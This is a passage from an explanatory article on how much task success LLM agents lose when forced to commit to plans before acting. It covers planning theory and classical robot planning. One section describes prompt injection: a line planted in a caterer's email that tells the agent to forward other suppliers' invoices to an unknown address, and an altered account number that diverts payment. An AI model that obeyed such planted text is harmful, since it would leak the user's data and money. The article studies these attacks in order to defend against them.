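# The capability cost of requiring agents to commit to plans before acting

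## What does it mean to commit to a plan before acting?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions and reading their results. In current systems, a large language model usually chooses the actions, taking a request in ordinary language and calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or making a payment. An agent's builder must choose how much it decides in advance. It can write out its whole plan first and then keep to it, or it can take one step, look at the result and choose the next. Planning researchers and roboticists faced this choice long before language models existed. A person can review a finished plan before anything happens, and outsiders find it hard to redirect, but the plan doesn't account for what the planner failed to foresee. The capability cost of commitment is the tasks the agent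 fails for that reason.

### An email from the caterer

Suppose an office manager tells an agent, "The caterer has emailed about Friday's lunch. Please pay her invoice and deal with anything she asks for." The agent has tools that search and read mail, open attachments, read the calendar, make payments and send replies. Each use of a tool is an action, and each result is an observation, such as the text of an email, the figures on an invoice or an error message from the bank.

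The planner is the part of the system that writes the plan, and the executor carries it out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes how a strong model typically plans and something simpler executes, such as a smaller model or a few lines of ordinary code.

When the request arrives, the agent has not yet read the email, which contains an invoice for €1,840 and a question about how many guests are coming.

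The strictest arrangement is a fixed plan, one that the planner completes before the first action and nobody revises during execution. Here it might be a list of four steps: find the caterer's latest email, read the amount and account number from the attached invoice, pay that amount to that account, reply that the money is on its way. The software around the model then does this:

```
plan = planner(request, tools)       # nothing read yet
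results = []
for step in plan:
    results.append(execute(step, results))
```

The list fixes which tools run and in what order, but the values passed to them can be filled in along the way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a request to send today's schedule to the boss becomes one calendar lookup and one email, with the recipient known and the body still empty. The caterer's agent pays €1,840, sends its reply and stops. It never tells her the number of guests, because no step on the list looks it up.

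A branching plan is still fixed, but it specifies in advance what to do under each of several possible observations. If the invoice exceeds the quote, the agent asks the manager before paying. If the caterer wants a guest count, it reads the calendar entry and replies; if she wants a delivery address, it sends the address. The agent can now answer the question about the guest count, but it can't answer one about allergies unless the planner wrote a branch for that too. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, a web agent that works this way. What Baya reads on a page can only fill in variables or pick among branches written beforehand.

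Under a third arrangement, the agent starts with the same four-step list, and the planner rewrites the remaining steps only if something fails. Replanning means changing the remaining steps in response to something observed during execution. If the bank rejects the account number, the planner can add a step that asks the caterer for a correct one. But her question about guests doesn't cause any step to fail, so the planner never replans and the question goes unanswered, as it did under the fixed list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists replanning on failure as the third phase of ordinary "plan-and-execute", so a system with that label may not have a fixed plan.

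The planner can also revise the plan after every step. Once the agent has read the email, the planner adds a calendar lookup and extends the reply. This lets the agent adapt to nearly anything, and it always has a written account of what it intends to do next, though that account can change completely after the next step.

Last comes the reactive agent, which has no written plan and chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. In the pseudocode that Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, give for web agents, slightly adapted here, the whole design is a loop:

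```
history = []
while not done:
    observation = observe()
    action = model(request, history, observation)
    execute(action)
    history.append((observation, action))
```

The agent reads the email, notices the question, opens the calendar, finds 34 guests, pays and replies. The usual form of this loop for language models is ReAct, short for "reason and act" (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's notation, the agent's context at step *t* is every observation and action so far, *c_t* = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a_{t−1}*, *o_t*). The agent draws its next action from a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*). ReAct also lets the model write "thoughts" between actions, which are added to the context but don't affect the environment.

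In a fixed list, every action depends only on *o*₁, except for the values that fill the blanks. A branching plan lets later observations affect the actions, but only through tests the planner wrote beforehand. A plan with a branch for every possible context would behave exactly like the reactive agent, but nobody could write one for a long task. If each of ten actions can have five distinguishable results, the plan needs 5¹⁰ paths, nearly ten million.

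### Plans in the prompt and plans in the software

Much of the literature uses "plan" for something looser than the caterer's four-step list. A plan can be looser in two ways, and confusing them makes experimental results hard to interpret.

One distinction is whether the agent has to follow the plan. A plan is enforced when the surrounding software makes the agent follow it, as in the loop over steps above. Many systems only put the plan in the model's prompt and then run an ordinary reactive loop. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such plans advisory. It examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent and found that compliance varied widely between models. GPT-5 mini, for instance, usually skipped the instruction to reproduce a bug before fixing it. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations and improved success.

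Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found the same departures from plans across web, coding and household tasks. When a model wrote a plan and a reactive loop then received it as text, only 22–45% of runs on three of four benchmarks carried out the steps in the declared order, even with extra steps allowed in between. For one model on coding tasks, the figure was 12%. Agents followed longer plans less often; on the household tasks, they followed plans of four or five steps in roughly 37–50% of runs and plans of six or seven in 5–21%. These figures are rough, since two people who judged a sample of 100 runs agreed only 71% of the time about whether the agent had kept to its plan. Still, departures are common enough to affect how we interpret scores. An agent that scores well with a plan in its prompt may have done so by departing from the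 plan, in which case its score tells us little about how much capability an agent loses when it must follow one.

The other form of looseness concerns detail. A plan can fix broad subgoals ("settle the invoice", "answer her questions") or every single action. The plan in the coding study by Liu and colleagues had four phases: navigate to the fault, reproduce it, patch it, validate the patch. Each phase leaves dozens of choices open. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a hybrid that enforces the broad steps and puts a reactive agent to work inside each one. The two distinctions are independent, so the caterer's email allows four combinations:

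| | Plan placed in the prompt | Plan enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad subgoals** | The model reads "settle the invoice, then answer her questions" and may do otherwise | The software opens each subgoal in turn; the model chooses the actions inside it |
| **Every action** | The model reads the four steps and may skip or add some | Only those four steps can run, in that order |

Only the bottom right cell is a fully fixed plan. An agent in the top right cell will probably answer the question about guests, since "answer her questions" leaves it free to open the calendar. But it also loses much of the protection. Piet and colleagues point out that a high-level plan fixed in advance still leaves the agent open to attack if a model works out how to perform each step while looking at the live page.

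### Why anyone would require it

The most intuitive reason to require a finished plan is that a person or a checking program can review everything the agent proposes to do before any money moves. Del Rosario and colleagues call the checking part a verifier and recommend it where mistakes are expensive or irreversible. An agent that decides as it goes can instead ask permission for each action, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how users click "approve" by reflex after enough prompts. Advance review is also limited, because the reviewer sees only what the planner knew. The step "Pay the amount on the invoice" looks harmless whether the amount turns out to be €1,840 or €18,400.

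Security is the main reason fixed plans have become popular again. Prompt injection is text planted in material that an agent reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. It works because language models process instructions and data as the same stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024, *AgentDojo*). Suppose someone has added a line to the caterer's email asking the agent to forward the last ten invoices from other suppliers to an unfamiliar address. A reactive agent reads that line just as it is choosing what to do next. An agent with the four-step list may read it too, but the list has no step for forwarding invoices, and the software will not run a step that isn't on the list.

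Piet and colleagues distinguish control-flow hijacking, where the agent takes actions outside its task, from outcome manipulation, where the task stays the same but its result changes. A fixed plan addresses only the first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that in their calendar example a planted instruction can still rewrite the body of the email to the boss. The caterer's case is worse, because an attacker who alters the account number on the invoice gets the €1,840 without adding a step.

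A rule that keeps new actions out of the plan also blocks actions the user wanted. The manager told the agent to deal with anything the caterer asked for, and a question about guests reaches the agent by the same route as a demand for other suppliers' invoices. The rule blocks new actions in response to either request. The same problem arises in every data-dependent task, meaning a task whose required actions are known only after the agent reads something during execution.

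Committing to a plan can also lower costs. A reactive agent calls its model once per action, typically with the whole history attached, and the number of actions isn't known at the start. With a fixed list of steps, the planner runs once and the number of steps is known. Practitioners disagree on where the savings lie. Del Rosario and colleagues want the expensive model to plan and cheap ones to execute, while Huang and Zhou suggest that the planner can be the cheaper model, and add that for simple tasks planning first is slower than just starting.

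An approved plan also gives auditors a record of what somebody authorised, which they can compare with the log of what the agent did. Reactive agents keep logs too, and Yao and colleagues counted readable reasoning among the advantages of ReAct, but those logs record the agent's actions and the reasons it gave at the time, not what it was authorised to do.

### Measuring the cost

The capability cost is how much committing to a plan lowers task success when the model, tools and number of attempts stay the same. If a reactive agent completes 62 of 100 tasks and the same agent under a fixed plan completes 50, the cost is 12 percentage points. Del Rosario and colleagues argue that making a model think through the entire problem first often improves its reasoning. If an agent gains more from this than it loses through rigidity, the cost is negative. Writing a plan and being held to it are separate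 changes, so an experiment would ideally vary them one at a time.

Holding everything else equal takes some work. Oota and colleagues gave every arrangement the same underlying model, task descriptions, tools, permitted actions and limit of 24 interactions with the environment, and repeated the runs three times. If any of these conditions differs between arrangements, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of commitment. A planner built on a stronger model than its reactive rival will make commitment look better than it is, and so will a fixed-plan agent with a clean `pay_invoice` function if its rival has to click through the bank's website. The agents must also start with the same information, which is easier to overlook. If the planner sees the caterer's email before it writes the plan, the plan is still fixed, but most of the uncertainty has gone.

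Repeated attempts cause the most trouble. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose an agent tries four tasks three times each. It solves the first task every time, the second and third once each, and the fourth never. Five of its twelve attempts succeed, so its average success rate on a single attempt, pass@1, is 42%. Its pass@3 is 75% because it solved three of the four tasks at least once, even though its ability is the same.

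Real differences are about this large. On the household tasks in the experiment by Oota and colleagues, a reactive agent built on the model DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 44% of the time in single attempts and reached a pass@3 of 60%. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, three tries at 44% would give 1 − 0.56³, or 82%. The lower actual figure suggests that the agent fails some tasks repeatedly. When an automatic judge had to pick one of the three attempts without knowing which had succeeded, the success rate was 53%. So a fixed-plan system can hide a sizeable capability cost if it takes three tries and doesn't report them. Pass@3 also assumes that failed attempts can be undone, which is true in a simulated kitchen but not for a bank transfer to a caterer.

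Five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, supply much of the evidence on language model agents:

- **WebArena**, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), sets 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and scores whether the agent achieved the goal.
- **OSWorld**, from *OSWorld* (2024), has 369 tasks on real desktop computers, often across several applications, with scripts that check the result.
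- **ALFWorld** is a text-based game of household chores, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it in the coffee machine.
- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, which the agent must resolve by changing the code.
- **AgentDojo**, by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines 97 tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat (one of them is to pay a bill kept in a text file) with planted instructions, for 629 security tests in its first version.

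Some of these benchmarks have aged. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems and solutions are in models' training data. This probably makes commitment look less damaging than it would on unfamiliar code, because a model that remembers the fix can write it into a plan without opening a single file. Task length matters too. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) reports that tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 tool calls, while its own 108 tasks average 318, so a planner that fixed every action in advance would have to foresee about ten times as many.

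## How large can the loss from a fixed plan be in theory?

Control theorists call a fixed sequence of actions open-loop. They call a rule closed-loop if it chooses each action from what the agent has observed so far. Such a rule is a policy, the π of the ReAct notation above. Let *w* stand for everything the planner doesn't know at the start, such as what the caterer's email asks for, and let *R* be the final score, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a task of *T* actions, the best average scores are:

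```
V_fixed  = max over sequences a₁, …, a_T  of  E[ R(a₁, …, a_T, w) ]
V_policy = max over policies π            of  E[ R(π(c₁), …, π(c_T), w) ]
```

Here *c_t* is the agent's context at step *t*, as before, and E is the average over the possible values of *w*. V_policy is never the smaller of the two, because every fixed sequence is also a policy, one that takes action *a_t* at step *t* whatever the context contains.

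MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) points out that the two values are equal in deterministic problems, since an ideal planner can work out every observation in advance. For other problems, the same lecture slides give the example of a two-game chess match. Bold play wins a game with probability *p_w* and otherwise loses, while timid play draws with probability *p_d* and otherwise loses. Atanasov's *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm* solves the match, treating a tie as a further chance *p_w* of winning. If *p_w* is 0.45 and *p_d* is 0.9, a player who chooses a style for each game beforehand wins the match at most 42.5% of the time. A player who looks at the score after the first game, and plays timidly only when ahead, wins 53.7% of the time, so a single observation makes the weaker player the favourite.

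Commitment also changes which first move is best. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent moves up or down twice. Moving down first earns 20 for certain. Moving up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. The second move must be up in one place and down in the other to earn 30, and the wrong move earns nothing. An agent that sees where it has landed before choosing its second move should go up first and always earns 30. An agent that must commit to both moves in advance would average 15 by going up first, so it should go down first and earn 20. If it plans as though it could adapt later, it will go up first and average 15.

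### No general limit

Suppose an agent faces *n* doors, one of which is open, each with equal probability. The agent sees which door is open when it arrives and has time to try only one. With a fixed plan, it must choose a door in advance, so it succeeds with probability 1/*n*. With a policy, it can choose after seeing the open door, so it always succeeds. Commitment therefore lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points with two doors and by 99 with a hundred. The ratio between the two success rates is *n*, which has no upper limit, so no guarantee of the form "a fixed plan achieves at least a tenth of what a policy achieves" can hold for all tasks.

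The result barely changes if looking uses up an action. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent may pick two items. One item is worth little but reveals which of *n* others holds a large prize. An agent that picks it first always gets the prize on its second pick. A fixed pair of picks earns at most 2/*n* of the prize on average, so the agent that can adapt earns at least *n*/2 times as much.

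Uncertainty alone doesn't cause the loss, though. If an agent can try locked doors without penalty, the fixed list "try door 1, try door 2, ..." always succeeds eventually. *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) gives a less obvious example from the code-breaking game Mastermind. With three positions and three colours, three guesses chosen in advance always yield enough information to identify the secret code. The guesses only gather information, and the player needs the answers only at the end. The loss arises when a wrong action in a fixed sequence uses up something the agent needs, such as its only attempt or the €1,840 it sends to the wrong account.

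### What branches restore, and their size

A branching plan with one branch per door always succeeds, but such plans can grow large. Suppose a task has eight stages and each can turn out in three ways. A full tree, with a separate continuation for every history, has 3⁸ = 6,561 leaves. If the branches rejoin after each stage, the planner needs only 3 × 8 = 24 cases.

Branches can rejoin when later choices don't depend on how an earlier stage turned out. In the caterer's task, the agent may need approval for a large invoice, but once it has paid, the answer about guests is the same whether or not it needed approval. Where a result does matter later, the plan needs separate branches for each outcome until then. If the outcome of the first stage affects the right response at all seven others, the number of cases rises from 24 to 3 + 7 × 9 = 66. If every outcome affects everything after it, the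 plan needs the full tree.

A short rule can describe a policy whose decision tree is very large. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, construct a packing problem with two types of item where the best policy is roughly to pack type A if the remaining space is odd and type B if it is even. With ten items of each type, the decision tree for this policy has at least 184,756 leaves. Atanasov gives a similar case with 10 states, 10 actions and 4 steps, which has 10⁴ fixed sequences and 10³¹ policies. Any one policy still fits in a table of 31 entries, because the current state contains everything about the past that matters. An algorithm that works backwards from the last step finds the best policy with 310 comparisons.

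So a branching plan can stay small even when many things might happen, provided the planner can list the possible outcomes and summarise the past compactly. Rejoining branches doesn't help with an outcome the planner didn't list, such as the caterer's question about allergies.

### Problems where the loss is bounded

For some families of problems, the loss has a limit. Dean and his co-authors proposed measuring the loss by the adaptivity gap, the largest value of V_policy / V_fixed over all problems in a family. A gap of 1 means observation never helps, and in the doors example the gap is infinite.

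Their own problem is the stochastic knapsack, which is easiest to picture as a scheduling task. A machine has one hour, each job has a known value, and nobody knows how long a job will take until it finishes. The last job counts for nothing if it runs over. Take three jobs of equal value:

| Job | Possible lengths |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 or 36 minutes, equally likely |
| 2 | 48 minutes |
| 3 | 24 or 54 minutes, equally likely |

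The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3, which completes 1.5 jobs on average. An adaptive scheduler also starts with job 1. If job 1 takes 12 minutes, job 2 fits exactly. If job 1 takes 36 minutes, the scheduler tries job 3, which fits half the time. The adaptive scheduler therefore completes 1.75 jobs on average, 7/6 as many as the fixed order.

Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds 4, however many jobs there are and whatever their lengths. Intuitively, because the lengths are independent, an agent that finishes one job learns how much time is left but nothing about the other jobs. An order that favours jobs with high value for their expected length therefore remains sensible however long the early jobs take. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the largest ratio known to occur from 1.25 to 1 + 1/*e*, about 1.37, so the largest possible ratio is between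 1.37 and 4.

They concentrate on a harsher version of the problem, in which running over forfeits everything already earned. This is closer to the situation of an agent whose last mistake can ruin the whole task. The gap in this version is at least 2 and at most 8.47. Checking the remaining capacity once can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1 + ln 2, about 1.69. Since the full gap is at least 2, a single check must still fall short by a factor of at least 2/1.69, or about 1.18, on some problems.

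Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved that in problems with diminishing returns, an adaptive plan can achieve at most *e*/(*e* − 1) times as much as the best fixed plan, or about 1.58 times. Diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity, means that each further item adds less the more the agent already has. In a survey of 100 people with a budget of 10,000 calls, for example, each person might answer any given call with probability 1/100. The best fixed plan calls each person 100 times and reaches a fraction 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ of them, about 63 people. An adaptive caller stops calling people who have already answered and spends those calls on the rest, reaching about 96. As the survey grows, the ratio between the two approaches *e*/(*e* − 1).

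The best fixed plan thus achieves at least 63% of what the best policy achieves. A short-sighted policy that always takes the best-looking next item is guaranteed only 50% under the general type of constraint studied, or 63% when the only constraint is the number of items. Short-sighted policies may do much better in practice than these worst-case guarantees, but a reactive agent that doesn't look ahead isn't guaranteed to achieve all of V_policy.

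The assumptions behind these constants don't hold for agents in open environments. Actions are not independent, because the agent learns from the caterer's email which of its other actions are worth taking, just as it learns which door is open. Without independence, the gap has no limit. The diminishing-returns result also requires that extra actions never hurt. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh remove that condition by deducting an amount from the payoff for each attempt. Suppose the deduction is 0.0948, each attempt succeeds one time in ten, and the first success is worth 1 while later ones add nothing. The best fixed plan makes one attempt and expects to gain about 0.005. An agent that may stop as soon as it succeeds expects to gain about 0.052, ten times as much, and the ratio is larger when successes are rarer. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) finds the same sensitivity to stopping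 in a variant of the knapsack problem. The gap there grows with a parameter of the problem and has no constant limit, even if the adaptive agent must follow a preset order and may choose only when to stop.

The theorems also assume that the planner has a complete list of possible actions and the exact probabilities of their results. Most assume partial credit as well, whereas a benchmark that scores only finished tasks gives no credit for completing seven jobs out of eight. Even where the assumptions hold, a limit of 4 still permits a large loss, since a fixed plan could succeed 20% of the time where a policy succeeds 80%.

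### How hard it is to find a plan

Planning researchers call a fixed sequence that works whatever the unknown facts turn out to be a conformant plan. Their name for a branching plan is a contingent plan. It might seem that a conformant plan, being only a list, would be easier to find. The complexity results point to a more awkward picture. They concern the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists that is certain to reach its goal, when a set of yes-or-no facts describes the world. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed the list:

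| What is uncertain | What the agent observes | Form of plan | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No need to observe | Sequence | PSPACE |
| Starting facts or results of actions | Everything | Branching | EXP |
| Starting facts or results of actions | Nothing | Sequence (conformant) | EXPSPACE |
| Starting facts or results of actions | Some facts | Branching (contingent) | 2-EXP |

PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. EXP allows exponential time, EXPSPACE exponential memory, and 2-EXP doubly exponential time. Each class contains the ones listed before it, and each planning problem is among the hardest in its class.

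The EXPSPACE result comes from Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*. A planner that won't be able to observe must track every state the world might be in and choose actions that suit all of them. Five yes-or-no facts give 2⁵ = 32 states but 2³² sets of states, more than four billion. The shortest conformant plan can have up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for *n* facts, because it may need to pass through a long series of these sets. An agent that sees everything always knows which state it is in, so its planner can work with the 32 states directly. Most software agents can observe only part of their environment. Rintanen shows that partial observation combines both difficulties, since the planner must handle both sets of states and branches.

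So forbidding observation doesn't make planning under uncertainty easy, and complete observation lowers the worst-case bound. Rintanen notes that when the agent observes nothing and needs only to succeed with at least a given probability, whether a suitable plan exists is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

For practical agents, the milder results may matter more. Haslum and Jonsson show that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a conformant plan of polynomial length exists. Bonet shows that allowing up to a fixed number of branch points leaves the problem in the same complexity class as allowing none. A language model writes a plan that looks plausible instead of searching exhaustively, so the theory is little help in predicting how long it will take. The theory does explain why we shouldn't expect a general procedure that quickly finds a guaranteed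 plan.

### Compounding errors

So far we have assumed an ideal planner, but real agents also make mistakes while carrying out good plans. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody corrects errors, a task of *T* steps succeeds with probability *p^T*. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. At 95% reliability, the success rate falls to 50% after about 14 steps.

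If the agent instead detects each failed step and retries it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The whole 20-step task then succeeds 0.9975²⁰ = 95% of the time, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises to about 277 steps. This assumes that the agent notices every failure, that a failed attempt does no damage, and that the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the agent notices only half of its failures, its success rate on the 20-step task drops to 59%.

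The improvement from 36% to 95% comes from checking results, and a fixed plan can include checks. For example, anyone can write "If the calendar lookup returns an error, run it again" into the plan before the task starts. The calculation therefore doesn't support letting agents replan, though people often cite compounding errors as a reason to do so. An agent needs actions outside the plan only when the plan itself is wrong.

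Sinha and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by giving models the plan. In each turn, the model looked up a word's number in a supplied dictionary and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes of their own, so the errors weren't independent. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in a single turn. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors at each one. Without correction, a 50% chance of getting a million steps right would require fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps.

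### When an imperfect agent should commit

An agent that checks its progress may abandon something that was working. The earlier example had 20 steps at 95% reliability, with detection and one retry. If, after each successful step, there is also a probability *w* that the agent wrongly decides it has made a mistake and ruins the task, each step succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*p*.

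| Chance of wrongly abandoning a successful step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 13% |

An agent that never checks succeeds 36% of the time, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 5%. In general, the break-even rate is *w* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the agent's reliability, so false alarms must be rarer than real failures. At 99% reliability, the break-even rate is only 1%. Reconsideration therefore becomes harder to justify as execution improves, unless the agent's judgement improves too.

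Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same kind of condition for any extra model call that may revise an answer. If a share *p* of answers is right beforehand, revision helps only when

```
correction rate  >  corruption rate × p / (1 − p)
```

The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers it spoils. At 75% initial accuracy, revision improves accuracy only if the correction rate is more than 3 times the corruption rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times, so if revision spoils more than one right answer in 19, accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong one.

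In experiments, letting a model revise its answers has sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 wrong answers, spoiled 10 right ones and rose from 35% to 85%. Reitich also reanalyses an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and went from 191 correct to 183. It reached 195 when the experimenters let it revise only the wrong answers, which suggests that it could fix some mistakes but couldn't reliably tell which answers were wrong.

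Challenging a model's answer can have the same effect. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) calculates the initial accuracy above which a challenge does harm. For the small model Qwen3-4B on a set of science questions, the threshold was 93%, above its accuracy of 86%. For OLMo-2 7B it was 74%, below its accuracy of 77%, though the estimated loss of 1.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of even the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. All these experiments used question answering, mostly with small or older models, so the rates don't transfer directly to current agents, but the same arithmetic applies. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that it affects strong reasoning models most, because they have many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix.

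Repeated revision can lower the accuracy of an agent that starts out well. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models each round of revision as having a fixed chance of keeping a right answer and a fixed chance of correcting a wrong one. Under this model, accuracy approaches the correction rate divided by the sum of the correction and corruption rates, regardless of where it started. If each round corrects 30% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones, accuracy approaches 86%, so revision helps an agent that starts at 60% but hurts one that starts at 95%.

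The same reasoning applies to whole plans. Say a plan is good with probability *g*, and a committed agent succeeds exactly when it is. Another agent reconsiders *k* times. It rescues a bad plan with overall probability *r*, but each time it reconsiders a good plan, it abandons it with probability *w* and then fails. Its success rate is *g*(1 − *w*)*ᵏ* + (1 − *g*)*r*, and committing is better when

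```
(1 − w)ᵏ  <  1 − r(1 − g)/g
```

If an agent's plan is good 80% of the time, and reconsidering it 20 times gives a 50% chance of rescuing a bad plan, the agent breaks even at *w* = 0.7%. The break-even value rises to 3.4% if the plan is good only half the time. For the 80% plan, it rises to 12.5% if the agent can get the same chance of rescue by reconsidering just once. An agent with a decent plan and unreliable judgement therefore does best to reconsider rarely, when the plan is most likely to have failed. Planning researchers were already measuring this trade-off on simulated agents in the early 1990s.

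## What did classical planning find about keeping or revising plans?

In the early 1970s, Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, departed from its plans, but only in ways its software allowed. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the robot perceived its surroundings and planned its own actions. It usually pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another called PLANEX carried them out.

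STRIPS describes each action by what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. To push a box through a door, for example, the robot and the box must be in the same room, and afterwards both are in the next one. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, work through a task in which the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS reasons backwards:

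1. No box is in room 1, but pushing one through the door from room 2 would put it there.
2. To push the box, the robot must be in room 2, and it isn't. Going through the door would take it there.
3. The robot can go through the door now, so the plan is to go to room 2 and then push the box to room 1.

STRIPS then stores the plan in a triangle table, which records the facts each step relies on and whether an earlier step supplies them. From this table PLANEX can read off, for each step, everything that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes and his co-authors call such a set of facts a kernel. The two-step plan has three:

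| Kernel | Facts that must hold | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A box is in room 1 | Stops |
| 2 | Robot and box are both in room 2, and the door leads to room 1 | Pushes the box |
| 1 | Robot is in room 1, box is in room 2, and the door connects them | Goes to room 2 |

After every action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the last to the first and acts on the first one that is true. If somebody has already carried the box into room 1, the robot stops without pushing anything. If a push fails and leaves the box where it was, kernel 2 still holds and the robot pushes again. If no kernel holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan, which is usually a few steps that bring the robot back to some point in the old plan.

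PLANEX can also change the details of a step. Before execution, the system replaces specific rooms and doors in the plan with variables unless the goal requires them. If a robot finds the door between the second and third rooms of its route locked, it may therefore go round through a fourth room, using the same kinds of action. An earlier version, which Fikes (1971) described in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, could skip steps that were no longer needed.

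This arrangement gives the robot a lot of flexibility for little extra planning. A plan of *n* steps needs only *n* + 1 kernels, because each kernel describes only the present situation, so the robot can continue the same way however it got there. Replanning from scratch after every step would have removed many of the same difficulties, but Fikes and colleagues considered it "too costly". *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (2026), a blog post named after the 1972 paper, reports that two of that paper's operations, reasoning backwards from goals and replacing constants with variables, can still produce policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

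But kernels contain only facts that the plan relies on, so an executor like PLANEX would not answer the caterer's question about guests, just as replanning on failure did not.

### The dispute over plans as programs

By the mid-1980s, some researchers doubted that agents should work from plans of this kind at all, partly for computational reasons. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* traces the turn towards reactive systems to practical and theoretical evidence that constructing plans by search was intractable without major changes.

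The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had a different objection. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, she studied people using a photocopier whose help system was designed on the assumption that they were carrying out a plan. When they understood the situation differently from how the system represented it, its instructions no longer fitted what they were doing. Suchman argued that people use plans as a resource and don't execute them like programs. For example, a canoeist may study a set of rapids and decide to keep left, but once in the water, she steers according to the current.

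Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar argument with a working program called Pengi. It played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi kept no plan and chose each move from features of the current scene, such as which bee was chasing the penguin. Agre and Chapman distinguished plans as programs, which determine what an agent does, from plans as communication, which an agent interprets as it goes. Directions to a railway station are a plan of the second kind, because "turn left at the church" leaves the walker to work out each step.

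Their distinction resembles the one between enforced and advisory plans. An agent that may interpret its plan copes better with surprises, but the person who approves the plan knows less about what the agent will do.

Marcel Schoppers introduced universal plans in 1987. These are in effect branching plans that specify a reaction to every situation a robot could encounter, so it never needs to replan. Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that such plans would be impossibly large. A robot with 20 yes-or-no sensors can distinguish 2²⁰ situations, about a million, and one with 40 can distinguish more than a trillion.

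A clever encoding can't make most universal plans much shorter, because there are too many of them. If the robot chooses between two actions in each situation, *n* sensors allow 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. A description of *k* bits can distinguish only 2ᵏ of them, so most plans need a description almost as long as the full table, which is about a million bits for 20 sensors.

This argument is sound for typical plans, but the plans people want are not typical. For example, the single rule "If there is an obstacle ahead, turn" covers half of all situations. Chapman made a similar reply to Ginsberg and showed that a small reactive program could solve a block-stacking problem that Ginsberg had used as an example. Neither of them settled how often real tasks have such compact solutions. The designer of a universal plan must also choose its sensors in advance, and the plan can't react differently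 to situations that those sensors can't distinguish.

### Why settled intentions help

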